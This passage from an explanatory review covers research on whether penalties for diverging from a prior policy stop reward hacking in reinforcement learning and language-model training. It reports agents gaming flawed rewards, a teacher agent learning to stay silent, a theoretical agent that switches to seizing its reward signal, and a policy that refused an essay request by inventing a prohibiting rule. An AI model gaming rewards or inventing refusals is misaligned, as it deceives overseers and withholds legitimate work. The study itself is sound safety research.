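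In the paper's reruns of the original method, improving the discriminator with more training raised the true reward in the pandemic and glucose tasks but lowered it in the traffic and tomato tasks. Without the extra training, the pandemic agent scored −12.84, below the prior's −12.01 in that experiment, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Max-Min beat the prior in all five environments. Its true reward was similar to the original method's on most tasks, and its worst-case reward was much higher.

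The penalty weight is also hard to choose, because the formula for β depends on r, which designers don't know. They could estimate r by scoring a sample of the prior's behaviour with the true reward. But the formula itself may not work well. When the researchers used it to set β in the tomato task, the original method scored below 1 for every value of r they tried, compared with 5.96 for the prior. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported scores of around 8 or more at similar weights. The papers don't explain the difference. Max-Min was sensitive to r, scoring between 6.7 and 8.2 for values from 0.2 to 0.6 but no more than about 1 outside that range.

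### When no penalty weight works

Even a perfect estimate of occupancy would not help if the intended behaviour is far from the prior. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested for this in four grid worlds. In each, they trained three policies. The safe policy learned in a version of the world without the hack and served as the prior. The hacking policy learned from the proxy, and the intended policy learned from the true reward. They then scored each policy by

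J(π, R_proxy) − βD(μ_π||μ_safe)

where D is either the KL divergence or √χ², and checked whether any β put the intended policy first.

Write J_s, J_i and J_h for the proxy returns of the safe, intended and hacking policies, and D_i and D_h for the distances of the last two from the safe policy. The intended policy beats the safe one only if

β < (J_i − J_s) / D_i

If the hacking policy is further away than the intended one, the intended policy beats it only if

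β > (J_h − J_i) / (D_h − D_i)

If the hacking policy is at least as close to the reference policy as the intended policy is, and earns more proxy reward, no value of β makes the intended policy score higher.

Suppose the safe, intended and hacking policies get proxy rewards of 10, 14 and 30, and the intended policy is at distance 2 from the safe one. If the hacking policy is at distance 5, β has to be below 2 for the intended policy to beat the safe one and above 5.3 for it to beat the hacking one, so no β works. If the hacking policy is at distance 12, any β between 1.6 and 2 works. In general, the intended policy has to gain more proxy reward over the safe policy per unit of distance than the hacking policy does.

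Opryshko and colleagues repeated the test with ten training runs per world. When policies chose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value, no run in three of the four worlds had a suitable β under any divergence. These three were the tomato task, a task where pressing a button earned points but moved a box the wrong way, and one where a switch made worthless rocks look valuable. In the fourth, where the agent could take a forbidden shortcut whenever a supervisor was absent, every run had a suitable β.

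The results were less clear when policies took the action that looked best but moved at random 5% of the time. With √χ², a suitable β existed in six of ten runs of the box task, four of the supervisor task, three of the tomato task and none of the rock task. With KL, one existed in four runs of the box task, five of the supervisor task and none of the other two. Even where every run had a suitable β, the same value did not necessarily work for all of them.

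The test considers only three policies. Training with a penalty might find a fourth that improves on the safe policy without hacking, even if it performs worse than the intended one. So the results show that an occupancy penalty can fail to select the best behaviour, but they don't show that it must either permit hacking or prevent all progress.

The results depend heavily on how good the prior is. For their tomato task, Laidlaw and colleagues trained the prior on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random, so it already behaved much as they wanted. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) objects to divergence penalties in general for this reason: with a poor prior, a strong penalty limits performance and a weak one lets the agent exploit the proxy.

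Opryshko and colleagues screen the agent's experience instead of penalising distance. When a reward differs from what the agent's reward model predicts, their method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimates and keeps the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the other. Agents trained this way performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all four grid worlds and in three simulated robot tasks.

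The method needs initial data that contain no hacking, though it doesn't need a safe policy to stay close to. In the tomato task, it also needed a model of the world that was unaffected by the false appearance of watered plants. If the reward model already rewards a hack, the screening will let it through.

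## Can a prior learned from people rule out what they would never do?

The penalties described so far take the prior as given. When developers learn it from demonstrations, it only approximates the demonstrators' behavior, and the demonstrations provide the least evidence about things those people never did. An agent can therefore stay close to the prior while doing something none of them would do.

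*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL penalty becomes unreliable when the prior is a careful statistical imitation of trusted people, and that collecting more demonstrations hardly helps.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Suppose an imitator watches a warehouse worker pass the junction 98 times without taking the shortcut across the work floor. The worker would never take it. But the imitator began by treating every frequency of shortcuts from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so Bayes' rule gives a 1 in 100 chance of a shortcut on the next trip. This is a reasonable estimate, since a worker who rarely takes the shortcut could also pass the junction 98 times without taking it.

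Write τ for the worker's policy and π0 for the imitator, which serves as the action prior. The divergence of the worker from the imitator is tiny:

KL(τ||π0) = ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats

A robot that copies the imitator exactly has KL(π||π0) = 0. But it takes the shortcut on 1% of trips and the worker never does, so KL(π||τ) is infinite. Cohen and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that KL divergence has no triangle inequality, so two policies can both be very close to the imitator and still be infinitely far from each other.

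Developers train an imitator by maximising the probability it gives to the recorded actions, which makes KL(τ||π0) small. An action the person never takes has zero weight in that sum, so giving it some probability increases the sum very little. Ruling out such actions requires KL(π||τ) to be small, and imitation training doesn't ensure that.

### How an agent can exploit the imitator's uncertainty

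An agent can amplify even a 1% chance of a bad action, especially in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Suppose an imitator is trained on conversations in which a teacher leaves 10% of turns empty. When something new happens, such as a student's first complaint, the imitator also assigns a 1 in 1,000 probability to the teacher staying silent from then on.

An agent that says nothing from then on incurs a penalty of 2.3 nats for the first empty turn (with β = 1) and a total of 6.2 nats for the first three. By that point, the imitator assigns permanent silence a probability of about 50%, so further silence adds little to the penalty. The total never exceeds ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, even over thousands of turns. If the imitator had kept the probability of an empty turn at 10%, the penalty for 100 empty turns would have been 230 nats.

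Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. This method considers every computer program that could explain the data and gives a program of length ℓ bits an initial weight of 2^(−ℓ). Each extra bit halves the weight, which is a mathematical form of Occam's razor.

For any program that predicts the person's actions, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event E first happens, then switches to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. Until E happens, both programs fit the data equally well, so no amount of data changes their relative weights.

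The extra length, Δ, covers a description of E, the reward function, a number that sets how much reward to aim for, and a fixed amount of code to search for a suitable policy. When E happens, the programs that switch hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it, and

KL(π||π0) ≤ Δ ln 2

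If Δ is 20 bits, for example, the high-reward policy diverges from the imitator by at most 13.9 nats, however long the agent follows it. Over 10,000 steps, that is an average of about 0.0014 nats per step. The agent can also copy the imitator until a suitable event occurs, which leaves all of its permitted divergence for when it switches to the high-reward policy.

More demonstrations don't tighten this limit directly, because the number of demonstrations doesn't appear in it. They help only by including simple events that hadn't happened before, so that the simplest event yet to happen takes longer to describe. This happens extremely slowly, because events such as the ten-billionth step of an agent's life are new when they arrive but easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen eventually grows more slowly than any computable function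 that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that a policy can earn nearly the highest reward while staying within a modest KL budget, but it doesn't show that such a policy is harmful. If the reward matched what the designers wanted, the policy would be welcome. To conclude that it would be harmful, Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent can get nearly maximal reward permanently only by doing something unsafe, such as taking control of the reward signal, and that it is clever enough to find a way to do so.

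Changing the measure of distance doesn't necessarily help. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved from some outcomes to others. A limit of five percentage points would let the robot take the shortcut 5% of the time even if a perfect prior gave it zero probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward. KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the prior gives zero probability, so they attribute the problem to the imitator rather than the penalty.

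### A teacher that learns to say nothing

To see whether real models behave this way, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The open language model Mixtral played the student and served as the teacher's action prior. After each of the student's replies, a second model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

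A fixed penalty per token worked poorly. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty large enough to restrain it stopped it from learning at all. The researchers therefore gave the agent a KL budget for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats, and built the policy so that it could choose how much of the remaining budget to use on each token. They kept three training runs for each budget and discarded a fourth 10-nat run in which the agent had learned much less.

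With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student also replied with nothing, and the second model rated an empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty turns are short, so the agent could collect many of these rewards in one conversation. It switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, and further empty messages added very little. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't make every turn empty, but it used almost its whole budget moving towards the same pattern.

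The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it chose the teacher with less training pressure, which was the 10-nat agent in the last column and the base model in the others.

| Judgement | Base model against 10 nats | Base model against 20 nats | 10 nats against 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 84.7% | 88.7% | 82.3% |
| More complex or unpredictable | 71.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |

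With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can make certain an outcome that has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the prior. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent is further from real teachers than from Mixtral. Their doubt is plausible, but they didn't measure how often real teachers behave this way.

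The experiment supports the part of the argument about amplification, since the agent turned an unlikely but simple pattern into its normal behaviour for a mostly one-off penalty. It doesn't test whether the policies with the highest reward are generally simple. Silence is simple regardless of its reward, and it earned a high reward here because of how the second model rated empty replies. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian imitator, that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, and that both the model and the training were too weak to validate the theory directly. They worry that better imitators will reason more like the ideal one and be exploitable in similar ways.

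### Why the total divergence matters

A low average divergence per token can be misleading. The researchers doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens and retrained the agents with the same total budgets, which halved the average allowance per token. But the share of empty turns stayed about the same with the 10-nat budget and rose with the 20-nat budget. The agent had already switched to silence, so most of the extra conversation was silent too.

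A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens and one of 10 nats over 256 both average 0.039 nats per token, but the agent with the larger total was silent more often. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total divergence. For an agent that works for weeks, this could mean adding it up over the whole period of use, since a limit that resets with each task would allow another switch each time.

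### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to fix this by changing the imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that uses several models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

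Suppose three models of the warehouse worker remain plausible:

| Model | Weight | Left | Shortcut | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| B | 0.3 | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| C | 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Weighted average | – | 88% | 1.5% | 11% |
| Pessimistic imitator | – | 80% | 0% | 10% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average, which gives the shortcut a 1.5% chance. The pessimistic imitator gives the shortcut zero chance and asks for help 10% of the time. To decide which models to consider, it ranks them by weight and includes a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. All three models qualify at α = 0.05, but model C drops out at α = 0.2.

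If the true model is among those considered, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

KL(π||pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π||τ)

Any policy that stays within a KL budget for the imitator therefore also stays within it for the person. For example, if A is the true model, a robot that always turns left is 0.22 nats from the pessimistic imitator and 0.11 from the worker. If the worker would never take the shortcut, no policy with a finite penalty can take it either, so the prior acts as a mask without anyone having to write one by hand.

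Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model always stays in the set with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. If w is 1 in 1,000 and α is 1 in 100,000, that probability is at least 99%. They also prove that requests for help become rarer, because the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is at most

K α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

for K possible actions. With three actions and the values above, the limit is about 7 × 10¹⁹, so the theorem would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than any real system will run. The result says that requests eventually become rare, but not that they do so soon enough to be useful.

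Requests for help became rare much sooner in a small simulation. An imitator recommended restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the agent it was imitating. A client would quit after clear evidence that the recommendations no longer matched their tastes. Over 20 runs, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help at an average of 487 out of 32,768 steps, though most steps required no recommendation.

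Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that events that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stay unlikely with the imitator. This guarantee is also weak in practice. With three actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it gives no information about a single step unless the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10⁻³⁹⁶. It is most informative for events that the demonstrator would never cause, because it limits their probability to zero.

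Nobody can run the general version of this imitator, because it has to compare too many models. Cohen and colleagues had no tractable approximation to test as a prior. They suggest that a group of separately trained networks might be a first step. However, they are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since all the networks might overlook the same possibility. The proofs also require that the true model be among those compared and that the designers estimate its initial weight. If the models disagree enough, the imitator may give zero probability to every action, so the agent needs a person to ask or a safe way to stop.

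This approach can also keep an agent from finding good solutions that no person would try. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* aims for performance somewhat above human level without catastrophes, and offers no way to reach the best possible performance. The earlier *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) applies pessimism to an agent that pursues reward instead of imitating. It argues informally that such an agent could significantly outperform some mentors while asking them for help less and less.

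### Asking for help and comparing models

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that asks a mentor when its situation is unlike any it has seen. The mentor's answers replace the prior knowledge that safe exploration otherwise requires.

Their agent measures how similar states are and assumes that what it learns in one state applies to similar ones. They prove that both its average shortfall from the mentor's reward and its rate of asking for help approach zero, even if mistakes are permanent and no state ever repeats exactly. But progress can be very slow when states have many dimensions. The total shortfall over T steps grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. Under this bound, halving the average shortfall takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million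 times as many with ten. The similarity measure also has to distinguish dangerous states from safe ones. If it rated a frozen road as similar to a wet one, the agent might not ask for help.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, compare several existing models instead of every possible one. Developers choose a number s of the k models and assume that at least that many are safe, without having to know which. In each round, the algorithm draws an answer from a random model and accepts it with probability

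(average of the s lowest probabilities for that answer) / (average of all k probabilities)

Suppose two of three models are safe, and the third has a hidden flaw that makes it produce a dangerous program half the time. If the safe models each assign that program a probability of one in a million, the algorithm accepts it about 6 out of every million times it comes up. If the three models assign probabilities of 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.2% to an ordinary answer, the algorithm accepts that answer about 95% of the times it comes up.

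After R rounds without an accepted answer, the algorithm declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. With ten rounds, the risk in this example is at most 1 in 100,000.

Unlike the pessimistic imitator, this algorithm is practical if developers can sample from each model and calculate its probabilities. Kalai and colleagues tested it on artificial distributions and image generation. For language models, the main obstacle is that even harmless models may give very different probabilities to the same long answer, so the algorithm could decline to answer too often. The algorithm also doesn't help if most of the models share a weakness, such as a prompt that gets around all their safety training. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) adds a record of past acceptance probabilities to identify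 and exclude unsafe models.

These two sampling methods control which answers a group of models outputs. Neither trains a reinforcement-learning agent against a pessimistic prior, so they don't yet test the repair for KL penalties.

### When the prior is too sure of itself

Neural networks trained on demonstrations can also have the opposite problem and rule out too much in unfamiliar states, including the right action. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied priors that predict a bell curve over actions, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. In a task where a simulated robotic hand had to open a door, σ₀ was small near the demonstrations and shrank almost to zero away from them, where the prior should have been least certain.

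Standard training encourages the network to use its capacity to fit the recorded actions. Nothing in the data tells it to be uncertain about states it has never seen. The KL penalty then becomes enormous, because for a policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

KL(π||π0) = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ₀)²] / (2σ₀²) − 1/2

Suppose the policy's mean is 0.5 from the prior's and its standard deviation is 0.1. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.5, the divergence is about 1.6 nats. Reducing the prior's standard deviation to 0.01 raises the divergence to about 1,300 nats, even though the means are no further apart. The penalty's pull on the policy grows even faster, becoming 2,500 times as strong, because it is proportional to 1/σ₀².

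Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable and led to worse final policies. Setting a minimum for σ₀ keeps the penalty finite, but the penalty still pulls the agent towards the prior's poor guesses in unfamiliar states. Distributions that give more probability to extreme actions reduced the problem but did not remove it.

They solved this by making the prior a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. Agents trained with this prior significantly outperformed leading methods on several simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. The experiments measured how well the agents did the tasks, not whether they avoided things the demonstrators would never do.

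Giving the agent more freedom in unfamiliar states helps it learn, but it also gives the agent the most room to exploit a flawed reward there. The demonstrations don't show what the person would do in those states, so a wide prior may allow harmful actions and a narrow one may forbid the right action. The tension between allowing actions and ruling them out also appears in theory. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that a cloned policy can perform well, but the proof needs a minimum probability for actions to limit the KL divergence, whereas the pessimistic imitator must be able to give actions zero probability. The imitator avoids choosing between a wide and a narrow prior by asking the person, which works only if someone is there to answer.

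### Quantilizers: a limit for every action

A quantilizer limits how much more likely an action can become than it was under the prior. It ranks actions by expected reward and samples from the best fraction q under the prior, such as the top 1% when q = 0.01. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the idea, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

Sampling from the top fraction means dividing the prior probabilities of the chosen actions by q, so no action can become more than 1/q times as likely:

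π(a) ≤ π0(a)/q

Expected harm, on any non-negative measure, therefore also rises by at most a factor of 1/q. If the prior causes a disaster with probability one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it with probability at most one in ten thousand. This limit holds without designers having to specify the disaster. Among all policies that meet this limit, the quantilizer gets the highest expected reward.

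A quantilizer's KL divergence from the prior is ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats when q is 0.01. Limiting only the KL divergence to that amount gives much weaker protection, since it would let a one-in-a-million disaster become about 38% likely. KL divergence is an average over outcomes, so a policy can stay within the limit while making one rare outcome far more likely, whereas a quantilizer can't make any outcome more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the prior.

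At the warehouse junction, where the designers' prior gives the shortcut a 1% chance, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes it 2% of the time, one with q = 0.1 takes it 10% of the time, and one with q = 0.01 always takes it. Only the rank of the shortcut's reward matters, not its size, as when an agent picks the best of N samples. A quantilizer protects against harmful actions only if they are much rarer than q under the prior.

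This can be hard to check for a learned prior. The bound multiplies the imitator's probability of harm, not the person's, and few datasets are large enough to show whether the imitator's probability is one in a million or one in a thousand. If it is one in a thousand, the same quantilizer could cause the disaster 10% of the time.

The limit also has to cover the agent's whole sequence of actions. If an agent quantilizes three decisions separately with q = 0.01, a particular sequence of three actions can become a million (100³) times as likely as under the prior. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

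*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) makes the second problem precise by splitting the true reward into the proxy reward and a hidden part. Suppose the hidden part is +100 for half of the demonstrated actions and −100 for the other half, so that it averages zero. If the proxy ranks the bad half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only bad actions, while imitation still averages zero on the hidden part. The useful guarantee therefore requires an upper limit on the hidden part, so that large hidden benefits can't cancel out large hidden harms in the average. If the hidden part has only a lower limit, either imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee than quantilization.

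Carey tested quantilizers on three games with flawed proxy rewards. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, and an agent trained on it stayed on a hill instead of going to the finish. In Hopper, the proxy rewarded a robot for leaning forward, so the robot fell over. In Video Pinball, an agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring fraction of human games, and in all three games they earned more true reward than the fully optimised agents.

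The comparison with plain imitation was less favourable. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, but in Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse. Of the three, the theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball. But the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and these networks only approximated one from a limited number of games.

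## Does a penalty for leaving the prior stop reward hacking in language models?

In RLHF, people usually compare answers written by the starting model (the prior) or a similar one, so the reward model learns little about other kinds of answers. A KL penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is most accurate. This is the main argument for the penalty. It assumes that the reward model is accurate on answers close to the prior's, but the prior itself can be flawed.

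There is good evidence that reward models become less accurate as the policy moves away from the prior. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small language models to summarise Reddit posts. They used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained a smaller proxy on its preferences. As the policy moved away from the prior, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own summaries fell towards 50%, the level of chance. In training with β = 0.01, the gold reward peaked about 100 nats from the prior and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

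But if the penalty only makes the policy leave the prior more slowly, developers could get the same benefit by stopping training earlier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) introduced this kind of test and found evidence of this. At a given distance from the initial policy, policies trained with a KL penalty earned no more gold reward than policies trained without one.

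### Rare errors with enormous rewards

With some kinds of reward error, no penalty weight is large enough to prevent reward hacking. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, with such errors, a policy can earn unlimited proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the prior, yet be no more useful than the prior.

They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. To see how the problem arises, suppose that under the prior, an error larger than M has probability 1/M². A policy could raise the total probability of answers with such errors to 1/√M and otherwise behave like the prior. Each of these answers adds at least M to the proxy reward, so the average gain is about √M. The divergence is

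KL(π||π0) ≈ (1/√M) ln(M²/√M) + (1 − 1/√M) ln(1 − 1/√M) ≈ (1.5 ln M − 1)/√M

The square root of M grows much faster than its logarithm, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as the gain increases.

| M | Probability under the prior | Probability under the policy | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 10 | 0.60 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 100 | 0.13 nats |
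| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.02 nats |

In the last row, the policy behaves differently from the prior in only one answer in a thousand. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, its average can rise by at most 0.001. Raising β to 100 would increase the penalty to only about 2, still far below the gain of 1,000. The usual formula for the optimal policy doesn't apply here, because its normalising constant, Z, is infinite for every β. (A √χ² penalty would be about 1,000 with β = 1, as large as the gain.)

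Errors like these are called heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above M shrinks more slowly than e^(−tM) for every positive t. If the probability were e^(−M), giving errors above a million a 0.1% chance would require a divergence of about 1,000 nats from the prior instead of 0.02.

The penalty works much better when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed under the prior, each with a standard deviation of 1. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy raises the average of each by 2, at a divergence of 4 nats from the prior, so half of the gain in proxy reward is real. Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed, independent errors, lowering β can raise the average true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit. They acknowledge that real errors probably aren't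 independent of the true reward.

Choosing only answers with a high proxy reward, as a quantilizer does, can have the same problem. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true reward, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to the prior's level, since almost every answer above a very high threshold is there because of its error.

### Do real reward models make such errors?

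Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with the larger one. Most of the score distributions looked like bell curves. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor guide to what a trained chat model would write.

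Random samples can miss very rare errors, so the researchers also used an optimisation method to search for texts that the 7-billion-parameter model overrated. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the prior but would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. That is a small gain for such a large divergence, very different from the example with M at one million.

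Training might also fail to find the errors the theorem describes, since a policy that starts at the prior would need about a trillion samples to produce a one-in-a-trillion answer. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to treat the penalty as a guarantee, but it probably doesn't explain much of the reward hacking seen so far. Future rewards could have heavier tails if they depended on quantities such as profits or views, which are occasionally enormous. Capping the reward would prevent this particular failure.

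### Training against a flawed judge

Developers increasingly use a language model as a judge to score answers that no program can check. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a KL penalty prevents policies from exploiting such a judge. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on its scores, then trained three language models for up to 1,200 steps to get high scores from the smaller judges.

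Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. With the non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, but the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges delayed this decline but didn't prevent it.

The researchers then used the largest non-reasoning judge, with 14 billion parameters, to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five settings ended in similar reward hacking. Liu and colleagues note that this agrees with the 2023 result from Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

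The sweep covered only one judge and one starting model. A penalty's strength also depends on the scale of the rewards, so a weight above 0.1 might have worked.

A high score from the gold judge doesn't prove that a policy is good either, because a language model used as the gold standard can miss reward hacking. Policies trained with some of the reasoning judges scored well with the gold judge, but when the researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies, they found the same trick throughout. Asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, for example, the model refused, invented a policy that prohibited such essays, and praised its own refusal. The same model beat a standard baseline about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. The researchers trained these policies without a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have prevented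 the trick.

### The size and direction of a change

A proof in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* explains why keeping the policy close to its prior may not be enough. Suppose a checker accepts a share p of the policy's answers, and training starts at the prior. If training follows the exact gradient of p − βKL(π||π0), this objective never falls below its starting value. Therefore

KL(π||π0) ≤ (p_now − p_start)/β ≤ (1 − p_start)/β

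A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the probability of hacking can change:

|P_π(hack) − P_π0(hack)| ≤ √(KL(π||π0)/2)

If the checker accepts 40% of answers at the start and β is 10, the divergence is at most 0.06 nats, so hacking can become at most 17 percentage points more common. With β = 0.1, the same calculation gives a limit above 100 percentage points, which guarantees nothing. The 17-point limit also applies to correct answers, so a penalty strong enough to give a useful guarantee can also prevent most of the learning.

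Within that limit, the penalty doesn't determine whether the policy gets better or worse. Suppose the checker accepts two answers to a question, and only one is correct. If the other answer were the correct one, the rewards and the penalty would be the same, so training would proceed in the same way. Any change that makes hacking less likely in one case therefore makes correct answers less likely in the other.

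*Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses this argument to prove that no method relying only on the training record can guarantee less hacking without risking fewer correct answers. The record includes every prompt, answer, reward and gradient. A penalty may still work well on a particular task, especially if the prior favours correct answers over hacks.

Such a prior doesn't remove the hacks, though. Suppose it gives correct answers a probability of 40%, accepted errors 10% and rejected answers 50%. With β = 0.3, the optimal policy gives them about 77%, 19% and 3%. One in five accepted answers is still wrong, and the probability of an accepted error has almost doubled. The optimal policy keeps the prior's odds between equally rewarded answers, as it did for the warehouse robot's two routes, so lowering β would leave the one-in-five share unchanged.

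### When the penalty undoes an improvement

Ordinary training can sometimes do better than that optimum. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a model with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication questions. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question. The model started with an accuracy of 44%, and about 13% of its accepted answers were wrong.

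When each wrong answer was accepted for only one question, training without a penalty reduced the share of wrong answers by about 10 percentage points and raised accuracy to 97.8%. Raising β to 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to its starting level and cut accuracy to 82.1%.

Without a penalty, training helped because the model used the same parameters for every question. A wrong answer that the checker accepted for one question counted as a mistake on the other 63, and training on those questions made the model less likely to give that answer to any question. When the researchers gave each question its own copy of the model, hacking no longer depended on how many questions shared the same wrongly accepted answer.

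The effect can also reverse. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer to all 64 questions, a higher learning rate raised the share of wrong answers by 60 percentage points. In that case, keeping the prior's mixture would be better. Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the prior's mixture of accepted answers is better than the one training would otherwise reach.

The experiment is far simpler than training a real chatbot. The answers had only two digits, the researchers deliberately taught the model wrong answers, and the direction of the effect sometimes depended on the learning rate. But it gives a clear example of a penalty reducing true accuracy by preserving the prior's mistakes.

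It also suggests that developers should fix errors that the model repeats across questions. In another test, the checker accepted one error shared by all questions and a different error for each question. Accuracy was 98.7% when the shared error was fixed and 90.9% when the same number of separate errors were fixed. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 percentage points.

### Checking some of the accepted answers

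If the checker can't distinguish correct answers from hacks, developers need another source of information. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* tests a method that audits some accepted answers for correctness. The method then adjusts training to make the hacks it finds less likely, but removes the part of the adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate.

In the main language-model experiment, a model with half a billion parameters had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The reward function checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that began with errors but ended correctly, so copying it always earned the reward.

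After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer during training raised accuracy to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. However, the audits always gave the right verdict. Getting reliable verdicts may be the hardest part on tasks such as writing persuasive but honest advice.

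### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Other researchers try to keep the policy where the proxy is accurate without tying it to a prior. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that many hacks lie on sharp peaks in the proxy reward. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer a high score only if it is formatted in a particular way.

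Their method, gradient regularisation, penalises the policy when small changes to its parameters would strongly affect the proxy reward:

maximise J(π, R_proxy) − λ‖∇J(π, R_proxy)‖²

Here ∇J is the gradient, which gives the direction and rate of the steepest increase in expected reward, and λ is a fixed weight. To apply the penalty, the algorithm calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, and calculates it again. In one experiment, this increased the time for each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. The added time was small compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the answers.

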